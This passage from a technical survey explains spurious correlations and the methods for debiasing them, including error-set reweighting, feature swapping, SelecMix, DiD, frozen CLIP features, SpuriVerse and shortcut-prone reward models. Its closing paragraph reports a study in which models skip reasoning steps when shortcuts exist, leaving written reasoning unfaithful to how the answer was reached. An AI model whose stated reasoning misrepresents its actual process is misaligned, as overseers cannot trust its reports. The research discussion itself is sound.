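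Updating the error set more often as the second model improves can lower worst-group accuracy. When Liu and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 88.6% with an update every 50 passes but 77.1% with one every 10. CVaR DRO, a related method that always trains on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss, reached 75.9%. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the examples it selected, compared with 19% of the fixed error set. Once a model has partly learned the conflicting examples, the examples with the highest loss are often difficult pictures from other groups.

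Other methods try to recover the groups. Liu and colleagues cite work from 2020 that clusters the training examples, and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) also uses how examples cluster in a network's features. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) is another attempt to infer unannotated groups. Clusters can just as easily reflect a bird's pose or the lighting, so these methods also need some assumption about which differences are spurious.

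### Making new conflicting examples

A network trained on the same 49 images of waterbirds on land 100 times in every pass can easily memorise them. Strong regularisation limits memorisation but doesn't make the examples more varied. Lee and colleagues therefore create new conflicting examples from the aligned ones, which already show the core feature in many forms.

The network has two encoders, one for core features z_c and one for bias features z_b. The bias encoder trains with the generalised cross-entropy and the core encoder with the relative-difficulty weights, and neither receives gradients from the other's loss. After 10,000 training steps, the method starts swapping bias features between images in a batch. It might combine the core features of a red zero with the bias features of a blue seven, and the core classifier must still predict "zero". The swap happens inside the network,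 so the method doesn't need an image of a blue zero.

Delaying the swapping helps because the two lists are poorly separated at first. On Colored MNIST with a conflict ratio of 1%, the two encoders scored 74.0% without swapping, 72.3% with swapping from the start, and 81.7% with delayed swapping.

SelecMix blends pairs of images whose labels and spurious features contradict the usual pattern. Hwang and colleagues find these pairs with an auxiliary network that places images with similar bias features close together. Suppose most zeros are red and most sevens are blue. For a red zero, the method may choose either the zero that the network places farthest away, ideally a blue one, or the closest image of another digit, ideally a red seven. The chosen image makes up at least half of the blend and supplies the whole label, so the result is a conflicting example with some of an aligned image added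 as noise.

Choosing which pairs to mix is essential. Ordinary *mixup*, which blends random pairs of examples and their labels, scored 46.2% on Colored MNIST at a bias-conflicting ratio of 1%, compared with 50.5% for ERM and 83.6% for SelecMix.

Hwang and colleagues ran all of these methods on the same datasets.

| Dataset | Conflict ratio | ERM | Learning from Failure | Feature swapping | SelecMix |
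|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.7% | 63.9% | 67.4% | 70.5% |
| | 1% | 50.5% | 78.6% | 80.2% | 83.6% |
| | 2% | 65.4% | 85.0% | 85.6% | 87.0% |
| | 5% | 82.1% | 89.4% | 89.9% | 91.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.3% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 38.1% |
| | 1% | 26.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 41.9% |
| | 2% | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.1% | 47.7% |
| | 5% | 42.0% | 51.0% | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.2% | 65.6% | 61.6% | 71.6% |

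On Colored MNIST, the gains are largest when conflicting examples are rarest, and SelecMix with 1% conflicting examples does slightly better than ERM with 5%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, SelecMix gains 12 to 17 points at every ratio but remains far below the roughly 80% that networks reach on unbiased data.

Swapping's advantage over weighting is less certain than the advantage of either over ERM. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% bias-conflicting examples, Lee and colleagues measured 52.5% for Learning from Failure, more than 11 points below the table's figure, although the two groups' ERM scores differ by only half a point. With 5% bias-conflicting examples, they found Learning from Failure slightly worse than ERM. On BFFHQ they ranked swapping above Learning from Failure, while Hwang and colleagues found the reverse. These methods evidently depend much more on implementation and settings than ERM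 does.

Arora and Mazumder synthesise hybrid samples for the harder case where the whole dataset is small and may contain only a few dozen conflicting images.

### What the biased model has to learn

All of these methods need a biased model that learns the spurious feature and little else. Hwang and colleagues tested this by measuring how often the biased network's output matched the spurious feature. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the biased network of Learning from Failure identified the corruption in 77.4% of images at a conflict ratio of 0.5%, but in only 55.6% at a ratio of 5%. At a higher ratio, the network is more likely to learn the object, so its errors are less reliable for finding conflicting examples. The auxiliary network of SelecMix identified the corruption in 95.5% and 87.3% of images at the same two ratios, though it needed an extra linear classifier for this test, so the comparison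 is not quite equal.

On BFFHQ, the biased network in Learning from Failure identified gender correctly 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. The method still improved accuracy there by nine points, so some of its benefit may come from emphasising difficult examples in general.

Identifying the conflicting examples more accurately does not always help. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting examples, SelecMix scored 43.4% when Hwang and colleagues gave it the true bias labels and 43.7% when it inferred the pairs. On BFFHQ, the true labels raised its score from 71.6% to 75.0%.

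Wrong labels are a more serious problem. If 1% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong, about 35 landbirds on land would be labeled "waterbird". A model that relies on the background would predict "landbird" for all of them, so they would enter the error set along with most of the real waterbirds on land. About two in five of the error set's images labeled "waterbird" with land backgrounds would be landbirds, and the second model would see each of them 100 times per pass. Annotating the backgrounds would not solve this, because the images do show land. In the experiments of Hwang and colleagues, SelecMix kept more of its accuracy under label noise than the other methods. They suggest that blending images makes a network less sensitive to individual wrong labels.

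### Choosing the settings without group labels

"No group labels" usually refers only to the training set. The figures for Just Train Twice depend on a validation set whose groups are known, and the choice of T and λ matters a great deal. When Liu and colleagues tuned by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by even more on CelebA than in the Waterbirds results described earlier, from 81.1% to 40.6% for Just Train Twice and from 77.2% to 24.4% for Learning from Failure. Both are below the 47.2% of a well-tuned ERM model. Tuning by average accuracy tended to select weaker regularisation and longer training, and extra weight stops helping under those conditions.

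The labelled set can be small. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, only about a dozen of which would show waterbirds on land. With a twentieth of the set, it reached 76.0%.

When no group labels exist, Yang and colleagues found that selecting the model with the highest accuracy on its worst label works surprisingly well. But benchmarks can make this easier than it would be in practice. In the standard Waterbirds validation set, each label is split evenly between backgrounds, so a rule that uses only the background scores just 50% on each label. On a random sample of the training data, as noted earlier, the criterion would not detect that rule.

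CelebA's validation set is about as biased as its training set, and the criterion probably works there for a different reason. Blond men make up only about 6% of blond people in the training data, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose only about six points of accuracy on the rare label "blond". But a model that relies too heavily on gender also tends to miss blond women, since most women in the dataset are not blond, and those errors lower its accuracy on "blond" further. The criterion is therefore most useful when the spurious correlation comes with a rare label, and least useful when the labels are balanced and equally biased.

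### When most examples are neutral

In the usual debiasing benchmarks, every value of the spurious feature is correlated with a label. Each background in Waterbirds is correlated with a kind of bird, and each colour in Colored MNIST with a digit. Kuang and colleagues argue that biases in real data rarely look like this and propose two quantities to describe the difference.

The *magnitude* of the bias of a feature value a is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, between the overall label distribution and the distribution among examples with that value:

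ρ(a) = Σ_y P(y) · ln[ P(y) / P(y | a) ].

It is zero if a says nothing about the label. The *prevalence* of bias in a dataset is the share of examples whose feature value has a magnitude above some threshold θ:

prevalence = Σ P(a), summed over all a with ρ(a) > θ.

Examples with none of these values are *bias-neutral*. They are neither aligned nor conflicting.

In Waterbirds, the magnitude is 0.96 for water and 0.43 for land. Both exceed a threshold of 0.1, so both backgrounds count as biased and the prevalence is 1. At this threshold, Kuang and colleagues report a prevalence of 1 for existing benchmarks, but only 0.08 for COCO and 0.15 for COMPAS. In COCO, a large collection of internet photographs, they examined the association between men and skateboards. In COMPAS, which contains a commercial program's scores for how likely convicted criminals are to reoffend, they examined the association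 between race and risk level.

Prevalence can be low even when a bias is strong. Suppose an object appears in 10% of photographs and raises the probability of a label from 50% to 95%. The object's presence has a magnitude of 0.83. To keep the overall probability at 50%, the label's probability in the other 90% of photographs falls only to 45%, so the object's absence has a magnitude of 0.005. The prevalence is therefore 0.1. Kuang and colleagues prove that, with two labels and two feature values, both values can be almost perfectly predictive only if the feature is split in nearly the same proportions as the labels. Waterbirds meets this condition, with water in 26% of the images and waterbirds in 23%, because the dataset was built that way.

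Two datasets are weak evidence for a claim about real data in general, although plots of two more, on income and credit, also look unlike the benchmarks. The contrast with the benchmarks is also less sharp than it looks from the numbers. For blond hair and gender in CelebA, the magnitude is about 0.18 for men and 0.03 for women, so the prevalence at the same threshold is roughly 0.4. For heavy make-up and gender, the researchers themselves find that CelebA resembles the constructed benchmarks.

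### How the methods fail at low prevalence

A biased network cannot use a shortcut on neutral examples, so it has to learn the core feature to classify them. If most examples are neutral, it learns to classify them well and its loss on them is low. Their relative-difficulty weights are then low, like those of aligned examples, so they contribute almost nothing to the main network's training, although they are the best source of information about the core feature.

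Kuang and colleagues tested this on versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 with different patterns of bias. The table gives accuracy on balanced test sets for ERM, Learning from Failure (LfF), and LfF with a correction called *Debias in Destruction* (DiD).

| Bias in the training data | MNIST, ERM | MNIST, LfF | MNIST, LfF + DiD | CIFAR, ERM | CIFAR, LfF | CIFAR, LfF + DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
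| All ten values, each 98% predictive | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 41.6% |
| One value in ten, 98% predictive | 89.8% | 63.4% | 89.1% | 65.1% | 54.2% | 63.1% |
| All ten values, each 50% predictive | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.2% | 64.3% | 55.4% | 62.8% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% | 67.9% | 52.0% | 57.3% |

LfF helps in the first row, the usual benchmark, but does considerable harm in the other three. On digits without any bias, it lowers accuracy by 24 points. Feature swapping showed the same pattern, with 75.2% accuracy on the unbiased digits. Applying these methods as a precaution, without knowing whether the data are biased, could therefore produce a much worse model.

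The second row tests low prevalence. Kuang and colleagues also describe the third row as low in prevalence, but by their formula each value there has a magnitude of 0.37, so at a threshold of 0.1 the prevalence is 1. That row is better read as a test of weak correlations. Kuang and colleagues also kept the default settings from the original papers, and tuning on a labelled validation set might have avoided some of the damage. For example, tuning could have set λ to 1 in Just Train Twice, which makes it ordinary ERM.

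MultiNLI offers some independent support. Its spurious feature, a negation word, is absent from most sentence pairs. Just Train Twice's error set contained 67% of the worst group, but that group made up only 2.2% of the set. These figures imply that the set contained about 30% of the training data, so most of it must have been ordinary mistakes. Liu and colleagues still measured a gain, from 67.9% to 72.6%. Kuang and colleagues, who used a stronger ERM baseline, found a loss, from 76.4% to 73.0%.

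### Destroying the core feature

DiD changes only the biased model's training data, so the main model still trains on intact data. It damages the core feature so that the biased model can learn little except the bias. For most image datasets, Kuang and colleagues cut each picture into patches and shuffle them, which breaks up shapes but preserves colours and textures. For text they shuffle the words, and for hair colour in CelebA they convert the faces to grey.

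On neutral examples, the biased model now has neither a shortcut nor a usable core feature, so its loss on them stays high and so does their weight. This recovers most of the lost accuracy on Colored MNIST, as the table shows, but in the last three rows average accuracy remains below ERM's on both datasets. On conflicting digits alone, in the version with one biased colour, LfF with DiD reached 90.5% and ERM 85.2%. On the corresponding CIFAR images, LfF with DiD reached 54.8% and ERM 55.9%.

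The correction also depends on patch size. For CIFAR images with one biased corruption, patches of 8 pixels raised LfF's average accuracy from 54.2% to 63.1%, while patches of 2, 4 and 16 pixels gave between 53.7% and 55.4%. The right size would be hard to find without a balanced test set.

Adding DiD to Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 65.3% to 82.7% on Waterbirds and from 73.1% to 81.6% on CelebA. Both baselines are lower than the 86.7% and 81.1% that Liu and colleagues had reported for Just Train Twice alone, so it is unclear how much DiD would add to a well-tuned version.

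Unlike the other methods in this section, DiD lets the user specify the core feature. Shuffling patches specifies that shape is core, and removing colour specifies that colour is. Most of the other methods assume that the easier feature is spurious. The user needs to know only what the task is about, which is usually much easier than listing everything that might be spurious. However, the operation must leave the spurious feature intact. Shuffling a photograph preserves the texture of water behind a bird, but it would break up a fire hydrant beside a car as thoroughly as the car itself.

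## Do large pretrained models remove the problem?

Most of the networks described so far were fairly small, and many had been pretrained only on ImageNet. CLIP was pretrained on 400 million captioned images and some newer models on billions, so their training data contain far more objects in far more settings than any benchmark. Whether this helps depends on whether the pretrained features include the core feature, whether a classifier fitted to data with few conflicting examples uses it, and whether the pretraining data bring biases of their own.

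### A plain classifier on frozen features

Many practitioners keep a pretrained network *frozen*, which means they leave its weights unchanged and fit only a linear classifier to its features. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, did this with UrbanCars, where the background and a second object are both shortcuts. With CLIP features, the classifier reached 81.18% overall but only 38.71% on the worst group in which both shortcuts mislead. (The paper's supplement gives the overall figure as 83.87%, which is probably correct, because the main text puts the gap between the two scores at 45.16 points.)

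The choice of pretrained network made a large difference. The same kind of classifier scored 62.90% on the worst group with features from SigLIP, another model trained on captioned images, and 80.65% with features from DINOv3, which processes only images.

The conflict ratio still matters. On BFFHQ, worst-group accuracy with CLIP features rose from 78.0% at a ratio of 0.5% to 82.8% at 1%, 87.6% at 2% and 92.0% at 5%. Even the lowest of these is well above the 56% to 57% that standard networks scored on young men and old women in the earlier experiments. On Waterbirds, however, the classifier reached only 73.7%, about the same as Liu and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50.

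### Asking a language model to name the bias

CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so several correction methods use text descriptions of a bias to find which direction to remove from the image features. PRISM prompts a language model for attributes that are likely to go with each class, and generates descriptions in which class and attribute vary independently. It then learns a projection that maps descriptions differing only in the attribute close together. PRISM-mini removes the attribute directions without training, and RoboShot also removes directions identified using a language model.

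Mertia and colleagues applied these methods to the CLIP features and then fitted the same linear classifier. In two more tests, they named the true biases themselves.

| Correction | Who names the biases | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.18% | 38.71% |
| RoboShot | Language model | 72.40% | 8.06% |
| PRISM | Language model | 61.49% | 3.23% |
| PRISM | Researchers | 67.94% | 17.74% |
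| PRISM-mini | Language model | 73.79% | 11.29% |
| PRISM-mini | Researchers | 76.61% | 20.97% |
| Pair-based method | Nobody | 90.59% | 81.18% |

A language model can predict that country cars often appear in the countryside. It has less basis for predicting the second object, which is there only because it was pasted into the UrbanCars images. But even with the spurious features correctly named, both versions of PRISM did worse than no correction.

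Mertia and colleagues suggest that this happens because the two biases overlap. The directions for background and object have a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Removing one leaves part of the other, and the classifier can rely on what remains.

This explanation seems incomplete. If each direction has length 1, removing the background leaves a piece of the object direction of length √(1 − 0.58²) = 0.81, compared with 1 if the two were at right angles. But a projection that removed both directions at once would leave nothing of either, whatever the overlap. The researchers also suggest that removing several directions destroys information about the class, which may matter more. A worst-group score of 3% is far below guessing, so the corrected features probably still contain usable shortcuts, along with less information about the car. The text directions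 may not match the shortcuts in the images well.

Methods designed for use without a trained classifier also did poorly in the comparison. When Mertia and colleagues classified images by comparing them with text prompts, uncorrected CLIP scored 0% on the worst group, and PRISM with the true biases scored 30.65%. Two other corrections reached 58.06% and 61.29%.

### Separating similar images from different classes

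Mertia and colleagues' pair-based method needs no description of the bias. In the frozen CLIP features, two UrbanCars images with the same class and background have an average cosine similarity of 0.630. The average falls to 0.589 when only the background differs and to 0.584 when only the class differs. Two images from different classes are therefore most likely to be close together if they share a shortcut. Of the 16 million different-class pairs in the training set, 18.1% share the background, the object or both, compared with 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs.

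The method learns a matrix W that transforms every feature vector. It starts from the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and adjusts W to reduce two penalties, where s is the similarity of a pair after the transformation:

- For very similar pairs from different classes, the penalty is max(0, s − m₁), which pushes them apart until s falls to m₁.
- For dissimilar pairs from the same class, it is max(0, m₂ − s), which pulls them together until s reaches m₂.

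A linear classifier fitted to the transformed features scored 81.18% on the worst group. Since W is also linear, the frozen CLIP features evidently contained enough information about the car for a nearly linear rule to do well, but fitting a classifier to the biased data in the usual way did not find that rule. Kirichenko and colleagues had found the same with smaller networks.

The reported percentages imply that each worst group has 62 test images, which gives a standard error of about five points. The improvement with CLIP is far too large to be due to chance, but the improvement with DINOv3, from 80.65% to 83.87%, is a difference of two images. On Waterbirds the method reached 80.0%, while group DRO and DFR reach roughly 90% with group labels. Like SelecMix, the method depends on pairs that include a bias-conflicting example. These results come from the developers' October 2026 preprint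 and have not been independently replicated.

### Using pretrained models to edit the images

Pretrained models can also change the training data. Sagawa and colleagues needed an outline of every bird to place the birds on new backgrounds, and a segmentation model can now draw those outlines. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses a segmentation model to isolate the object in each training image and a diffusion model to generate four new backgrounds around it. The paper then trains a ResNet-50 to produce similar features for versions of the same object, and fine-tunes the network with group DRO.

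The method reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% for ERM. But group DRO alone reached 91.6% and DFR 92.3%, so the generated images added little there. On MetaShift, the method reached 81.7%, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative. The method needs group labels, and someone must specify the relevant object for the segmentation model.

### Biases from pretraining, and the effect of scale

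A model used *zero-shot* is not trained on the benchmark. It compares an image with descriptions of the possible classes and chooses the closest, so any reliance on a shortcut must come from pretraining or from the wording of the descriptions. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models this way, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters.

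The first two rows of the table show rank correlations, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both quantities and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The last row shows the average change, in percentage points, when only model size increased.

| | ImageNet, average accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
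| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Change in larger models | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

Larger models recognised objects better, but they were not reliably better when two shortcuts misled them. On the UrbanCars images, model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy when both shortcuts pointed to the right answer, but only 0.16 when both pointed to the wrong one. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that scaling improves the use of context, which helps only when the context is reliable.

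The evidence that larger models are worse on UrbanCars is weak. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.2 points across 26 overlapping comparisons within 11 sets of models, but it rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. In one set, accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then 70.0%, then 78.4% as the models grew.

These swings may partly reflect the wording of the descriptions. A zero-shot model that favours one answer will do badly on some group even if it ignores the background. Sarridis and colleagues described the cars by type, such as "pickup", because words like "country" could also match the scenery. With a larger set of prompt templates, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still low.

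They consider the quality of the training data more important. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. But the models also differed in design, and other comparisons in the study are less favourable to filtering. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although those trained on DataComp-1B scored 28 points higher on CelebA.

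More data may not always help either. *Causal-HalBench* (2025), which tests whether a changed context makes models report objects that are not in the picture, found that some newer models were more susceptible to spurious correlations than older ones. It attributes this to larger training sets. Sarridis and colleagues, however, found that models trained on more data tended to do better. Neither comparison completely isolates the amount of data.

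The effect of size also varies between model families. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) used software diagrams whose arrows contradict what the labels suggest. On one set of diagrams, larger models did better in the Qwen3 family and worse in the InternVL3.5 family. On another set, most of the larger open models did worse than the 2-billion-parameter models.

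### SpuriVerse

UrbanCars and CelebA each test one or two known shortcuts. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, instead collected many different ones from the mistakes of a strong model:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious features, and human annotators agreed in 194 cases. In one example, an umbrella might suggest rain although the sun is visible.
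3. For each case, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all twenty.
4. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature present.

This left 124 questions about original images and 1,240 about synthetic ones. The best of 15 models answered 37.9% of the questions about original images correctly, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

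A score below guessing is not very surprising, because GPT-4o had already answered every question wrongly, so each had a tempting wrong answer. The last filter is also loose. If a model were 60% accurate on both sets of ten pictures, a gap of three pictures would still appear by chance about one time in eight, and each question could pass on any of three models. Nobody appears to have published SpuriVerse scores for models released in 2026, so the 37.9% applies to models from early 2025.

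Yang, Lee and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to avoid shortcuts in general. They fine-tuned two models on some of the spurious correlations and tested them on others. The SpuriVerse columns show accuracy on original images whose correlations were absent from fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B, SpuriVerse | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, SpuriVerse | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
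|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Original SpuriVerse images | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic SpuriVerse images | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic and ordinary images | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

The researchers suggest that the models learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene. But the obvious answer is wrong in every SpuriVerse question, so a model could also improve by learning to reject obvious answers. This overcorrection would explain why accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 to 17 points, and a test set of only bias-conflicting examples cannot detect it. With mixed data, both models still gained about 30 points on SpuriVerse while losing 7 to 9 on ordinary questions, which suggests that they learned more than to reject obvious answers.

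### Language models trained on biased data

Pretraining on text does not protect a classifier from biased fine-tuning data. Liu and colleagues found that language models with standard fine-tuning did badly on the worst groups of CivilComments and MultiNLI.

Larger generative models show similar problems. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on questions about what characters in a story believe. When the training questions allowed shortcuts, the models did well on similar questions but generalised poorly, whether they were trained on worked examples or with reinforcement learning. On data without shortcuts, the larger model was more accurate, scoring 83.1% after training on worked examples, compared with 77.4% for the smaller model.

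In chat models, the spurious feature can be the phrasing of a request. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced such patterns in Tülu 3, an open model whose fine-tuning data is all public. About 250 examples taught the model to reject false claims in questions such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. It also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, because the question had the same form.

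Here, a false claim in that form is bias-aligned and a true one is bias-conflicting. When Murray and colleagues added examples of true claims with correct answers, the model rejected fewer true claims. Removing the examples of false claims also helped. They also report preliminary evidence that later reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen such patterns.

### Reward models that ignore the image

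Developers often train chat models with a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r that is meant to reflect human preferences. The reward model itself learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, by minimising

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, training a chat model against it rewards that shortcut.

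In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) used three datasets of questions about images. They trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on new examples from the training dataset and 68.1% on the other two datasets. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered the first figure by only 1.2 points, so the text alone was enough to predict most preferences.

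One of the datasets, POVID, shows how this can happen. Its rejected answers are good answers with errors inserted, and the insertions often added descriptions irrelevant to the question. A model can learn to penalise such descriptions without checking them against the image. The reward model trained on POVID scored 100% on matched data but as low as 47.8% elsewhere.

To correct this, Li, Wen and colleagues trained a second reward model on the text alone and gave each example the weight

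L_text / (L_text + L_full),

where the two losses belong to the text-only model and the full model. This is the relative-difficulty weight of Nam and colleagues, with a text-only model in place of the biased network. Taking away the image guarantees that the second model cannot learn the intended comparison between image and answer, much as shuffling patches prevents a biased network from learning shapes.

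Average accuracy on the other datasets rose to 78.5%, and accuracy on matched data fell slightly to 90.2%. The remaining gap of almost 12 points may partly reflect other differences between the datasets, such as who or what judged the answers. The correction also made the reward models more useful for choosing answers. On a general test of visual skills, the score without selection was 43.4. It fell to 39.9 when one of the standard reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each question, but rose to 44.5 when the corrected version did.

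### Prompting and reasoning

If a model has the information it needs, a better prompt might be enough to make the model use it. Yang, Lee and colleagues tried two prompts on the original SpuriVerse questions. They either asked the model to reason step by step, or warned it that the image might contain spurious features and asked it to describe them before answering.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 11B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
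|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 16.1% | 35.5% | 37.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25.0% | 33.1% | 37.9% |
| Warning about spurious features | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |

The warning raised all three models' scores by 14 to 26 points and changed their accuracy on ordinary questions by no more than two points. Fine-tuning on synthetic images produced higher scores but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions much more. Murray and colleagues found that instructions placed before a conversation can suppress particular unwanted patterns, but someone has to know about a pattern to write an instruction against it.

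General reasoning helped less consistently. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini had the two highest scores on the synthetic SpuriVerse images, 50.0% and 51.5%, but scored only 29.0% and 33.1% on the original ones.

Later work also finds spurious features in the reasoning itself. *SWEET* (2026) notes that the accuracy of reasoning models depends on how a problem is presented as well as on the reasoning it requires. It identifies spurious features by changing the problem, then edits the model's weights to suppress their influence, without further training. It reports better robustness on five reasoning benchmarks and on versions with added distractions.

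*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studied a simpler case, small arithmetic problems such as (a − b) × c that sometimes have a shortcut. For example, if c is 0, the answer is 0 regardless of a − b. Models trained on these problems skipped the intermediate step more often when a shortcut was available. This is harmless when c = 0, but it means a written chain of reasoning does not guarantee that the model used every step to reach its answer.
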